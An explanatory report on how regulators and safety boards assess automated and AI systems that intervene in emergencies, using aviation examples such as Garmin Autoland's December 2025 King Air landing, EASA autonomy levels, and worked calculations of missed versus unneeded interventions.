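# Assessing AI systems that act on their own in emergencies and under high workload

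## What the system does and what the assessor must decide

Assessing an automated emergency system means judging, before it enters service, whether to let it act without waiting for a person. Some machines have long been allowed to do this. A protective relay disconnects a failing power line in a fraction of a second, and an implanted defibrillator shocks the heart of a patient who may already have collapsed. Engineers wrote the rules for both by hand. Developers now propose to give similar tasks to artificial intelligence (AI), here mostly software that learns its behaviour from training examples and has little service history in these roles. The assessor, who may be a regulator, a hospital safety board or the operator of a power grid, has to decide with limited evidence and with methods developed for other kinds of machine.

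An *intervention* is an action that the system takes on its own authority, and the *trigger* is the measured condition that sets it off. *Authority* covers what the system may do, for how long, and who can stop it. For example, a small aircraft with a single pilot might have an emergency-landing function. If the trigger indicates that the pilot can no longer fly, the function takes control, chooses an airport and lands the aircraft. Conventional automation of this kind landed a King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, in 2025. The hypothetical function may also contain learned parts, which changes what an assessor can conclude from such a landing.

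### Emergencies, degraded operation and high workload

In an *emergency*, serious harm will follow unless someone or something acts within a limited time. *Degraded operation* means working with sensors, equipment, communications or staff partly lost. Under *high workload*, tasks demand more attention or time than the operator has.

| | Cockpit | Control room | Hospital ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The only pilot loses consciousness | A large power station drops off the grid and the frequency falls | A patient's heart stops |
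| Degraded operation | Ice blocks an airspeed sensor | A network fault cuts off readings from half the substations | The night shift is two nurses short |
| High workload | The pilot diverts in bad weather while handling radio calls and a checklist | Hundreds of alarms arrive within minutes | One nurse has three patients getting worse at once |

One of these situations can lead to another. For example, a blocked sensor can set off alarms that take up the pilot's attention and turn an ordinary flight into an emergency. The situations still deserve separate treatment, because evidence from one is of little use in assessing another. Trials with an unconscious pilot and perfect sensors don't show what the function does when the sensors disagree. Under high workload, the person is still acting, so an intervention can interfere with an action they have already started.

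The usual argument for automation in emergencies and under high workload is that people perform worse in these conditions. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a position paper on AI in critical infrastructure, point out that people under stress make more errors of judgment and attend to less. They also warn that the stream of alerts from an AI system can overwhelm an operator. A system marketed as reducing workload may therefore increase it.

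### Four outcomes

Suppose that action really is needed. The system may act in time and do the right thing. It may act late, or do the wrong thing. Or it may not act at all, which is a *missed intervention*. If no action was needed and the system acts anyway, that is an *unneeded intervention*. (Most of the time nothing is wrong and the system stays quiet. That is the correct result, and it fills nearly all the hours in service.)

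Late or wrong actions need their own category because a simple count of hits and misses hides them. Detecting that the pilot is unconscious counts as a hit even if the function then steers for an airport with a closed runway. A correct landing plan is likewise useless if it arrives after the *time available*, which runs from the first sign of trouble until nobody can prevent the harm any more.

Sharma and Pursiainen use the older terms "errors of omission" and "errors of commission", and trace both to the inputs, the processing, or the execution of the output. For the emergency-landing function, that could mean a faulty sensor, a wrong judgement about the pilot, or a badly flown approach. All three can cause the same crash but need different repairs, so an assessor can learn little from the number of failures alone.

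It is also hard to say when an intervention was "needed". If the system takes over from a healthy pilot and lands safely, the flight record will look like a success even though the intervention was unneeded. In other cases, the pilot might have recovered a minute later, and no one will find out. The assessor has to define a needed action before anyone starts counting, or the makers will be free to decide afterwards, case by case.

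### The ordinary safety-assessment cycle

Safety engineers have a standard way of deciding whether a machine is safe enough. They list the ways its failures could affect the whole operation, classify each effect by severity, and set a maximum tolerable probability for it, which is lower for more severe effects. They then use analysis and tests to show that the design stays within those limits. If it doesn't, they change the design and repeat the process.

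Civil aviation has unusually detailed guidance on this. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration advisory circular for makers of large airliners, describes one acceptable but optional approach. It is built around *failure conditions*. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people that one or more failures or errors cause or help to cause, taking into account the phase of flight, bad operating conditions and outside events. One example would be a function taking control from a healthy pilot close to the ground. The circular sorts failure conditions into five classes.

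| Class | Effect on aircraft and occupants | Effect on crew | How rare it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | None | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | Slightly more work | May happen in the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | Not expected in the life of each aircraft, but perhaps several times across a number of them |
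| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too much work for the crew to do its tasks accurately or completely | A few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | Not expected in the total life of all aircraft of the type |

The FAA assigns probabilities to these phrases, down to about one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic conditions, but treats the numbers as a complement to engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

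The table's crew column lists excessive workload and incapacitation near the bottom, as bad results that the design must make rare, but they are the starting point for an emergency-landing function. The ordinary cycle also relies on the crew in a way that such a function cannot. The FAA does not consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors. The analysis may assume that the crew will take the required action if they can recognise the warning and the action doesn't overload them. An analyst can't assume this of an unconscious pilot, and the assumption is doubtful for an overloaded one.

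Three methods do most of the analytical work.

*Functional hazard assessment* comes first and works from the top down. For each function, analysts ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, and classify the result. They can do this before the detailed design is settled, and they revise the assessment as the design develops. The FAA also wants them to consider a system's normal responses to abnormal outside conditions. An intervention can be wrong even when every component works as designed, for example if the function takes over when a pilot slumps to pick up a chart.

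*Failure modes and effects analysis* works in the other direction. Analysts list how each part could fail and trace the consequences upwards. For instance, a height sensor that sticks at one reading might make the function level off the aircraft too early or fly it into the runway.

A *fault tree* starts from one unwanted event, such as "the function does not act although the pilot is unconscious", and traces it back to the combinations of smaller events that would cause it. If either of two events is enough, their probabilities roughly add, as long as both are small. If both must happen, their probabilities multiply. For example, if each of two sensors fails on a given flight with probability *p*, both fail with probability *p*². Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent. The FAA therefore treats a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are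 independent, and two sensors on the same power supply may well fall under that rule.

Assessors must rely on analysis for much of their work because testing alone is not enough. Engineers could once test simple equipment completely, but the FAA acknowledges that they may be unable even to determine all the states a complex system can be in, let alone test each one. The accepted substitute for exhaustive testing is *development assurance*, which is planned, documented work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation, with more rigour where a malfunction could do more harm.

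### Who decides and who can override

The harm an error can do depends partly on whether a person can still step in. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems on this basis in its concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, March 2024). The concept paper divides each of Levels 1 to 3 into two steps. A paper EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation directors in September adds a Level 0 below them.

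| Level | What the system does | Who decides | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | No link to any decision | Nothing to override |
| 1A | Improves the information a person works with | The person | The person acts, so nothing to override |
| 1B | Supports the person's choice of action | The person | As at 1A |
| 2A | Carries out actions within a preset division of tasks | The person, or the system under the person's direction | The person, for every decision and action |
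| 2B | Shares decisions and tasks with the person, and reallocates them as events unfold | Both, with the system partly independent | The person, for every action |
| 3A | Decides and acts | The system | The person, for selected decisions, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts | The system | Nobody |

Interventions begin at Level 2, but the emergency-landing function would probably count as Level 3A if someone on the ground receives an alert and can stop it, and as 3B otherwise. EASA assigns each system one fixed level according to the most it can do, and tells applicants in doubt to assume the higher one. A conscious pilot could presumably switch the function off, but it is meant for emergencies in which nobody in the cockpit can override it. The scheme covers the function only if it contains a trained model.

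Guidance for those upper levels is new. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that extends coverage to Level 3, and accepted comments until 12 August. A blog summary of the draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes an arrangement in which an independent monitoring system replaces human monitoring, which would be one way to fill the empty cell at 3B.

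Some pilots would rather not give the system that much authority. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, reports the European Cockpit Association's view that human operators must remain the sole decision-making authority. This rule is easy to understand for normal flight, but if a lone pilot passes out, it leaves no decision-maker on board. A defender of the rule would have to say who on the ground would decide, and how fast.

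Sharma and Pursiainen would instead let machines act alone where people are physically too slow, such as when stopping a cascade of electrical failures within milliseconds. They would keep unexpected crises under human command because no one can anticipate what those crises will demand. Both principles are sensible, but they conflict when an emergency is unexpected and also too fast for people to handle.

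### Learned systems and conventional automation

Engineers write the rules that conventional automation follows, and they can trace each behaviour back to a requirement. A learned system gets its behaviour from data. Nobody writes down the rule a trained model uses to distinguish a sleeping pilot from one looking at a map, so no reviewer can check it line by line.

This changes what counts as evidence. In conventional safety assessment, as EASA explains, only hardware fails at random. Analysts put no failure probability on the software and rely on development assurance to keep mistakes down. For a learned component they can measure an error rate, which looks like an advantage. EASA's suggested calculation starts from the error on the data used in development and adds an allowance for unfamiliar data, the *generalisation gap*:

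error in operation ≈ error in development + generalisation gap

These are averages, which EASA concedes is a problem. If pilots almost never lose consciousness, a model that always reports a healthy pilot has a tiny average error but misses every emergency. EASA therefore wants developers to choose an error measure that reflects the hazard and to look for the conditions in which errors cluster. It also acknowledges that connecting probability in machine learning with safety analysis remains difficult.

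The measured rate also holds only inside the *operational domain*, the declared conditions in which the system should work. Emergencies and degraded operation tend to push a system out of it. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that in truly novel conditions an AI system may freeze, fall back on brittle routines, repeat earlier responses or behave erratically, but they offer no experiment to show how often this happens. Hand-written rules also fail in situations their writers did not foresee, but a learned system's limits are harder to find by reading the design.

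Duplication is also less reassuring, because two models trained on similar data may make the same mistake on the same flight. EASA asks developers to check that errors in supposedly independent channels are uncorrelated. For now, it will not accept models trained on labelled examples in airborne items at assurance levels A and B, the two most demanding, and it is stricter still about models trained on unlabelled data. This rule would exclude a learned emergency-landing function that needed either of those levels.

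A good record with conventional automation is only partial evidence about a learned successor. The FAA calls a system "conventional" only if its function, technology and intended use all closely match those of approved systems in common use. A learned replacement may match on function and use, and evidence about those can carry over, such as how passengers and air traffic controllers react when a machine takes control, the consequences of an unneeded landing, how handback (the return of control to a person) goes wrong, and how often the shared sensors fail. But the technology differs, so a thousand clean landings by a rule-based function are almost no evidence of how often a trained model will misjudge the pilot. Retraining raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since the new version may behave differently from the one that produced the record. Issue 02 avoids part of this problem by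 covering only models that developers freeze before approval.

### The assessor's questions, in order

EASA suggests questions for regulators to start with, including what the system should *not* be used for and whether the human role is realistic when things go wrong. For a system that intervenes in emergencies, the order of the questions also matters, because an assessor can't weigh unneeded interventions before deciding which ones are needed.

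1. What may the system do, on which trigger, in which operational domain, and when must it stop?
2. How often will action be needed, and what does a missed intervention cost compared with an unneeded one?
3. What are the worst failure conditions, and could a single event disable several safeguards at once?
4. What does the design assume that people will notice and do, and is there time for them to do it?
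5. Do the person and the system perform better together under high workload than the person would alone?
6. What evidence covers conditions too rare to have turned up in ordinary testing?
7. How much of the case rests on experience with conventional automation, and does that experience transfer?
8. Should the system have this authority, or a smaller one, and what would make the assessor take it away again?

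## Specifying when the system may act and when it must stop

A specification should settle seven things before anyone tests the system: the trigger, the authority, the warning and the time people have to cancel, the actions, the messages to others, the end state, and the handback. Engineers have to choose these together. Giving people a long time to cancel does little harm before a gentle descent, for instance, but is useless two seconds before a collision.

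Garmin Autoland is a real system whose choices the assessor can use for comparison. It uses conventional automation to do much the same job as the emergency-landing function, and two regulators have described its behaviour in detail. Garmin, an American avionics maker, won the first approval for it in 2020. More than 2,500 aircraft now carry it, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*.

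### Three kinds of trigger

The simplest triggers depend on the state of the vehicle or plant. The *Pilot's Operating Handbook* (2019) for the Daher TBM 940, a single-engine turboprop, lists three conditions that start an automatic landing: someone presses the emergency button, the autopilot's wing-levelling mode has run for two minutes, or an automatic emergency descent has reached 15,000 feet. The last two concern the aircraft's state, which instruments measure well, and engineers can check the thresholds on the ground. But neither establishes the pilot's condition, which the system has to infer.

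A trigger can also measure the state of the person, most simply by prompting them to respond. *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper from IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, describes how Garmin does this. If the pilot hasn't touched anything for a long time, a message prompts them to press a key to confirm they are alert. If they stay inactive, the aircraft descends and then lands itself. A pilot who is busy with something else may also fail to respond, so this trigger is least reliable under high workload.

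Control inputs can also be misleading, because an incapacitated pilot may still make them. In February 2024 the co-pilot of a Lufthansa airliner had a seizure over Spain while the captain was in the toilet. Centrum.cz's *Jeden pilot šel na WC, druhý zkolaboval*, a Czech account of the official Spanish report, reports that in the first 46 seconds he involuntarily switched off a flight-control computer and pushed a rudder pedal with a force of up to 488 newtons, roughly the weight of 50 kilograms. The autopilot compensated, but a monitor that only counted control inputs would have recorded an active pilot.

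Physiological sensors might do better. In *Real-Time Assessment of Mental Workload Using Psychophysiological Measures and Artificial Neural Networks*, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell (2003) tested seven people on a computer task that imitates cockpit work. They recorded brain, eye, heart and breathing signals, and a neural network used these to classify each person's state as they worked. The network was right 85% of the time at baseline, 82% in the easy version of the task and 86% in the hard one. Those results are good for a laboratory, but an error rate of about one in six is far too high for a system that takes over an aircraft. The study also measured workload, so the same method may not detect that a pilot is unconscious.

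Some designs assume that a good enough sensor will exist. *Toward single pilot operations*, by Martins, Lieb and colleagues, presents SAFELAND, a European concept for airliners with one pilot. SAFELAND relies on a health monitor to detect total incapacitation, but the paper gives no accuracy for it. The paper cites an Australian study in which a pilot became incapacitated on about one flight in 34,000. At that rate, a monitor that raised a false alarm on only one flight in a thousand would produce about 34 false alarms for every real case.

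The third kind of trigger measures the time left before harm. Some fighter aircraft carry a system that keeps working out the last moment at which a pull-up would clear the ground, and pulls up at about that moment if the pilot hasn't. It doesn't matter to this system whether the pilot is unconscious, distracted or overloaded. Suppose that a person needs eight seconds to notice, understand and act, and the machine then needs two seconds to respond. With more than ten seconds left, the system can leave the matter to the person. With less than two, the machine is too late as well. So it should act in between:

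machine's response time < time left < person's time + machine's response time

Acting late in this range avoids interfering with a pilot who is already reacting, but it leaves little room for a wrong estimate. The method also works only when the system can predict the harm. The time before an aircraft hits a mountain is easy to calculate, but if the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is flying level with two hours of fuel, the time remaining is little help in deciding when to step in.

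### The King Air landing of 20 December 2025

Autoland, triggered by the state of the aircraft, completed its first landing in a real emergency in December 2025. Most of what is known about events in the cockpit comes from a statement by the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, which appears in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025).

Daleo reports in *Garmin's Autoland Passes First Real-World Test* that the King Air left Aspen, Colorado, at around 1:43 p.m. with two pilots and no passengers. It rapidly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks. *Autoland in Practice*, an article by the flight-training school BGS, gives three to five minutes of useful consciousness at 25,000 feet.

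The loss of pressure set off Garmin's emergency descent mode. According to the British Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), the aircraft then normally turns left by 90 degrees and descends to 15,000 feet, although manufacturers can change these settings. If the descent mode is still on at that point, Autoland activates. The King Air's pilots left it on, and Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

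A synthetic voice then announced "pilot incapacitation" on the tower frequency and said the aircraft would land in 19 minutes. Ryan Barstad, a pilot who had just left the same airport, told AIN that he also heard someone report the pressure loss on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The King Air landed safely around 2:20 p.m.

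Buffalo River Aviation says the pilots left the system engaged on purpose. They were in cloud and ice over mountains, they didn't know why the pressure had failed, and the Garmin systems were "binary (all-or-nothing)". According to the company, the pilots watched the system and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned.

| What the system registered | What its design inferred | What was true, according to the operator |
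|---|---|---|
| Cabin pressure had fallen below the safe limit | The pilots might lose consciousness | Both pilots put on oxygen masks immediately |
| The descent mode was still on at the target height | Nobody was able to switch it off | The pilots chose to leave it on |
| Nobody cancelled the landing | The pilots were incapacitated | Both were conscious and monitoring the flight |

The pressure reading was apparently correct. The error was to treat a pilot who had not cancelled as unable to cancel. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* mentions a check for pilot responsiveness after the descent, but a conscious pilot who wants the system to continue can leave that check unanswered too.

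AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reported that the FAA had announced an investigation and that the National Transportation Safety Board said it was collecting information to decide whether to open one. Neither agency's statement explained the pressure loss or assessed the pilots' condition. The radio calls partly support the operator's version, since they show that at least one pilot could speak.

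It is still debatable whether Autoland needed to land the aircraft. The aircraft had to descend, whoever flew it, but the flight manual supplement, quoted by the aviation news outlet The Air Current, limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation". If the operator's account is right, the landing was an unneeded intervention by that standard, even though the pilots found it useful.

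The limit in the manual also supports the safety argument. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that an aircraft that has lost its pilot has little chance of a good outcome. Garmin could therefore certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than airliners' automatic landing systems. A system that failed in one landing out of a hundred would save nearly all the aircraft that would otherwise be lost, but it would be a poor substitute for two healthy pilots. Straub said Garmin was learning from the event, and the company is revisiting some of its assumptions.

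### Authority when time is short

Other manufacturers give their systems less to do. IFATCA describes an emergency descent system on the Airbus A350 that acts if the crew don't react within 15 seconds of a pressure warning. It descends to an altitude where the crew can breathe and leaves the landing to them. Dassault's business jets have a similar mode, which stays on until someone disengages the autopilot. A descent is easy to reverse, and one of two pilots will probably recover enough to land. A lone pilot who has had a stroke may not recover, so a system that can descend but not land could only delay a crash.

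The best-known argument for letting automation make such decisions comes from Toshiyuki Inagaki, a researcher on human–machine systems. In papers from around 2000, he considered an engine failure during take-off. Before each take-off, pilots work out a decision speed. They should brake if an engine fails below that speed and continue if it fails above it, because they may not have enough runway left to stop. When an engine fails just below the decision speed, the aircraft keeps accelerating while the pilot recognises the failure and decides what to do. By the time the pilot brakes, it may be too late to stop safely.

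Inagaki compared the expected losses under different divisions of authority. He concluded that the pilot should have the final say unless there is too little time to decide, in which case it should pass to the automation. He also wanted the automation to signal each action beforehand so that it would not surprise people.

The system can be wrong even when a human would be too slow to respond. A faulty sensor could produce both a false alarm and the false conclusion that nobody has time to check it. Designers also partly determine how much time there is. An earlier or clearer warning might give the pilot enough time to respond, but a designer who wants the system to have more authority has less reason to look for a way to provide one.

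Pilots may add that they will be blamed for decisions they couldn't control. Anna Dietrich, a certification consultant, told The Air Current that only people and organisations can be accountable. According to the article, the King Air pilots would almost certainly have been faulted if the landing had gone badly, whether or not they had the information to supervise it.

The worry about false alarms seems to me the most serious of these, because better warnings and clearer liability rules would not remove it.

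Inagaki's reasoning supports the King Air's descent, because the pilots would have had only minutes if their masks had failed. But it doesn't support landing without asking whether anyone in the cockpit could fly, because there was plenty of time to ask when the voice announced a landing in 19 minutes.

### Warning and cancelling

According to the Civil Aviation Authority, Garmin's system allows up to 10 seconds to cancel after someone presses the button and two minutes after an automatic activation. This difference is sensible because a person who presses the button usually meant to, while an automatic activation may be based on a wrong assessment of the pilot. Two minutes is acceptable because the urgent part, the descent, has already happened. Tests are needed to show whether pilots manage to cancel in the time they have.

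Pilots also need to be able to stop the system after the window has closed. In September 2024 an object struck a Cirrus jet on its approach to Austin, Texas, and the pilot reported that the impact set off the emergency landing sequence. IFATCA cites preliminary data showing two activations of 10 seconds each, after which the pilot landed normally. On Garmin's system, pressing the autopilot disconnect button once cancels the landing at any point.

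Letting the pilot stop the automatic landing with a single press is ideal for a healthy pilot, but someone having a seizure could press the button by accident. According to Garmin's launch text, reprinted by 50skyshades, the display then shows passengers how to restart the landing, but a pilot flying alone has no passengers to do this. SAFELAND would instead disable the cockpit controls and let the pilot take them back after a false alarm. This protects against accidental presses during a seizure, but could delay a healthy pilot when the system is steering towards danger. A compromise would be for the system to release the controls at the first press and take them back if the pilot then fails to answer a question.

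People can also intervene in an automated process without cancelling it entirely. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes several ways to do this. A person can pause the process, take over detailed control for a while, or temporarily change its data or thresholds, after which the automation resumes. The King Air pilots might have liked to take back the radio while the system kept flying. A recording quoted by The Air Current suggests that they could talk only on the emergency frequency unless they cancelled the landing.

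### Actions and fallback modes

The specification has to list what the system will not do as well as what it will. After activation, Autoland normally flies straight and level for 25 seconds, which the FAA says gives controllers time to move other traffic. It then picks an airport within 200 nautical miles or its fuel range, whichever is less, and flies there. The Civil Aviation Authority says that Autoland will not abandon the landing if something is blocking the runway, and that some software versions may choose a closed runway. Both the FAA and the Civil Aviation Authority say that it does not respond to collision-avoidance instructions, although IFATCA, citing a magazine article, says that it can.

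The system also depends on people not obstructing the controls. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* says that whoever is in the front seat should keep their hands and feet clear of the moving controls, especially the rudder pedals. An unconscious pilot slumped over the controls can't do this, so the designer has to decide how much force the system should be able to overcome.

A *fallback mode* is what the system does when it can no longer do its job properly. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G insulin pump has one with two stages. The pump normally adjusts the insulin supply every few minutes using a glucose sensor under the skin. If the readings stop or look unreliable, it switches to a steady rate based on the patient's recent needs for up to 90 minutes. If the problem persists, it returns to the rates that the patient and doctor programmed in advance, and the patient has to manage without automatic adjustment.

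The pump gives up control in steps, and the time limit stops it from running indefinitely on old information. This works because a preset rate is tolerable for a while and the patient can usually respond to an alarm. Neither condition holds for long in an aircraft with an unconscious pilot. According to the FAA, if Autoland loses its satellite signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns. That is reasonable for a short interruption, but the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel.

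### Messages, end state and handback

Autoland's main radio message says "pilot incapacitation" whatever triggered the system. Controllers benefit from a short, unmistakable phrase, and the Civil Aviation Authority tells them to assume a medical emergency. But the message presents an inference as a fact. In the King Air case, the error also spread to a public monitor of AI incidents, where OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025) describes the pilot as incapacitated. "Pilot not responding" would have been nearly as short and closer to what the system could detect.

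After the aircraft lands, Autoland stops it on the runway and, on some types, shuts down the engines. Autoland could in principle clear the runway for other aircraft, but it has no information about where people and vehicles are. Stopping with the engines off lets rescuers approach safely, but it blocks the runway.

Handback can happen earlier if the pilot recovers. But someone who has just regained consciousness may be able to press a button without being fit to fly. The system should require some evidence that the pilot understands the situation before it stops monitoring, and should show clearly whether it or the pilot is flying.

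### A specification for the emergency-landing function

The table applies these choices to the invented function. Its times are starting values, which tests may change.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Operational domain | Flight above 1,000 feet with one pilot, working satellite navigation and a suitable runway within range |
| Trigger | Someone presses the emergency button, or the pilot leaves a question on the display unanswered for 60 seconds. The question appears after ten minutes without control inputs, after erratic flight or after a loss of cabin pressure. A learned monitor that watches the pilot may bring the question forward but cannot start a landing |
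| Authority | Level the wings or descend at once if the aircraft's state requires it. Choose an airport and land only after the button or an unanswered question. Nobody on the ground can override the function |
| Warning and cancelling | Spoken and visual warnings for the full 60 seconds, or for 10 seconds after the button. One press of the disconnect button returns control at any time, but the function takes over again if the pilot does not answer the question within 15 seconds |
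| Actions | Fly level for 25 seconds unless terrain is close, then fly to the chosen runway and land |
| Messages | "Pilot not responding" or "pilot requests automatic landing", whichever applies. A conscious pilot can use every radio frequency |
| Fallback | If satellite navigation fails, hold a safe height, report the failure and resume the landing when the signal returns |
| End state | Stopped on the runway with the brakes on and the engine off |
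| Handback | To a pilot who has pressed the disconnect button and answered the question. A voice and the display confirm who is flying |

The pilot answers the question by entering a number shown on the display, which a random movement is unlikely to enter, and then chooses between flying by hand, holding level and, if too ill to fly but still conscious, landing automatically. This is the Level 3B version of the function, which has no ground override. The fallback still has no safe outcome if the signal never returns, so the analysts will have to treat permanent signal loss as a failure condition.

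With this design, the King Air would have descended automatically, and the pilots could then have chosen to hold level while they talked to controllers and looked for the fault. They would also have had to read a number and type it in while wearing oxygen masks, in cloud and ice. If they had been too busy to do so within a minute, the function would have treated them as unconscious.

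## Weighing missed interventions against unneeded ones

Any function that can take over when a pilot is unconscious will sometimes do so when the pilot is only busy. The assessor therefore has to decide how many unneeded interventions to accept for each emergency the function catches. The acceptable number depends on how rare emergencies are and on how likely a missed intervention and an unneeded one each are to kill someone.

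### Why most activations can be false

Suppose that single pilots become unable to fly once in every million flight hours, and that the emergency-landing function detects 95% of these emergencies but also takes over from a healthy pilot ten times in a million hours. That error rate is low, since a function that checked the pilot once an hour would classify healthy pilots correctly 99.999% of the time.

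But pilots are healthy for almost all of those million hours. On average the function will activate correctly 0.95 times and falsely 10 times, so the share of genuine activations is

0.95 / (0.95 + 10) ≈ 8.7%

The low share comes from the *base rate*, which is how common the emergency is in the flying that the function monitors. A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because even if the function caught every emergency, the share would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the false activations from ten to one would raise it to 49%.

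A function that is wrong about eleven times out of twelve may still be acceptable, because its errors differ in severity. A pilot who cancels a false activation loses a few seconds, whereas a missed emergency will probably end in a crash.

### Expected fatal accidents

A simple formula brings in those costs. The expected number of fatal accidents per million flight hours, R, is

R = λ[(1 − d)h + d(1 − s)] + φug

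| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Emergencies per million flight hours | 1 |
| d | Share of emergencies that the function detects | 0.95 |
| h | Chance of death in an emergency without help | 0.9 |
| s | Chance that an intervention succeeds | 0.97 |
| φ | Unneeded interventions per million flight hours | 10 |
| u | Chance that the pilot fails to cancel an unneeded intervention | 0.3 |
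| g | Chance that an uncancelled one kills | 0.05 |

The formula adds up the risk of death in three cases. The function may miss the emergency, detect it but fail to land the aircraft (which the formula treats as always fatal), or take over from a healthy pilot and crash.

- Missed emergencies: 1 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- Failed interventions: 1 × 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0285
- Unneeded interventions: 10 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.15

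The total is about 0.22, compared with λh, or 0.90, without the function. The function therefore reduces fatal accidents by three quarters, even though more than nine in ten of its activations are false. It also causes two thirds of the accidents that remain.

The function stops being worthwhile when R reaches λh. Solving for φ gives the break-even rate:

φ = λd(h + s − 1) / (ug) = 0.8265 / 0.015 ≈ 55

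With these values, the function would do as much harm as good if it took over from healthy pilots 55 times in a million hours. At that rate, fewer than 2% of its activations would be needed.

This margin depends heavily on λ. If emergencies were ten times rarer, the break-even rate would fall to 5.5, and a function with ten unneeded interventions would cause more deaths than it prevented (R would be about 0.16, against 0.09 without the function). The true value of λ is hard to establish. The Australian figure of one incapacitation in about 34,000 flights equals roughly 15 per million hours if a flight lasts two hours, but it may include pilots who felt ill and could still have landed.

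The values for s and u may also be too optimistic. The success rate s may be far lower in real emergencies, because whatever disabled the pilot may also have damaged the aircraft, and u may be far higher if the pilot is busy or confused when the function takes over.

### Setting the threshold

A detector usually produces a score, and the function acts when the score passes a threshold. If developers lower the threshold, the function catches more emergencies but also takes over from more healthy pilots, so d and φ rise together. An assessor should therefore insist on both figures for the same threshold, because measuring d at a low threshold and φ at a high one makes the function look better than it is at any single threshold.

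The table shows three invented settings of the same detector, with all the other values unchanged.

| Threshold | d | φ | Share of activations that are genuine | Fatal accidents from missed emergencies and failed interventions | Fatal accidents from unneeded interventions | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.80 | 2 | 29% | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 10 | 8.7% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
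| Low | 0.99 | 40 | 2.4% | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Each additional emergency that the function detects avoids h + s − 1 = 0.87 fatal accidents, and each additional unneeded intervention causes ug = 0.015. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile if it adds fewer than 58 unneeded interventions for each extra emergency detected. Going from the high setting to the middle one adds about 53, which is just under this limit, but going from the middle to the low one adds 750, which is well over it.

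Developers can also improve the tradeoff itself. A better sensor can raise d without raising φ, and so can waiting in some situations. The 60-second question in the specification gives a busy pilot time to answer. The delay adds very little risk for an unconscious pilot if the aircraft is flying level at a safe height, but it could be fatal close to the ground.

### When the system causes the death

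The high and middle thresholds lead to almost the same number of fatal accidents, but at the middle threshold the function itself kills healthy pilots five times as often. Someone who looks only at R would narrowly choose the middle threshold, a choice many people would find hard to defend.

One reason is that the victims are different people. A pilot who dies because the system failed to intervene was already in mortal danger, while a pilot killed by an unneeded intervention would almost certainly have landed safely. Many moral traditions treat causing a death as worse than failing to prevent one. The maker and the regulator will also have to answer for the deaths the system causes.

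Established safety assessment tends to support the same conclusion, because it limits each dangerous failure separately, regardless of the system's benefits on other flights. At the middle setting, unneeded interventions cause 150 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. The FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition on a large airliner is about one per billion. A small aircraft with one person on board wouldn't have to meet that limit, but the size of the gap suggests that lives saved on other flights would not be enough to justify the accidents. Garmin's argument for a lower reliability standard doesn't apply to unneeded interventions, because the aircraft still has a pilot.

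On the other hand, no pilot knows before a flight whether they will have a stroke or the function will misfire. If every pilot faces the same risks, the function lowers each pilot's chance of dying from 0.90 to 0.22 per million hours, so a pilot choosing for themselves would want it. This argument seems good when the same people bear both risks. It is weaker for a young pilot whose risk of incapacitation is a tenth of the average, because the function may make that pilot less safe. It fails for people on the ground, who can be hit by an aircraft that a healthy pilot would have landed safely.

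An assessor who wants to count deaths caused more heavily than deaths not prevented can multiply φug by a weight. With the invented values, the function remains worthwhile until the weight reaches about 5.5. There is no agreed weight, so the assessor should report the two kinds of death separately to let others apply their own.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has faced this trade-off with the automatic ground-collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on its fighters, a conventional automated system that pulls the aircraft up at the last moment. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a cautious system would interrupt them constantly.

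Earlier systems only gave warnings, and Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) considered the excess of nuisance warnings the main limitation of the technology at the time. They reported that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings or switched the systems off.

The designers of the automatic system ranked three requirements. The first is to do no harm. The second is "Do Not Interfere", meaning that the system must not act unless a collision is imminent. Avoiding the ground, which is the system's purpose, comes third. According to the FAA VAIL project's introduction to these systems, the second requirement matters because pilots will turn off anything that keeps interfering with normal flying, and because repeated unneeded pull-ups could distract or disorient them.

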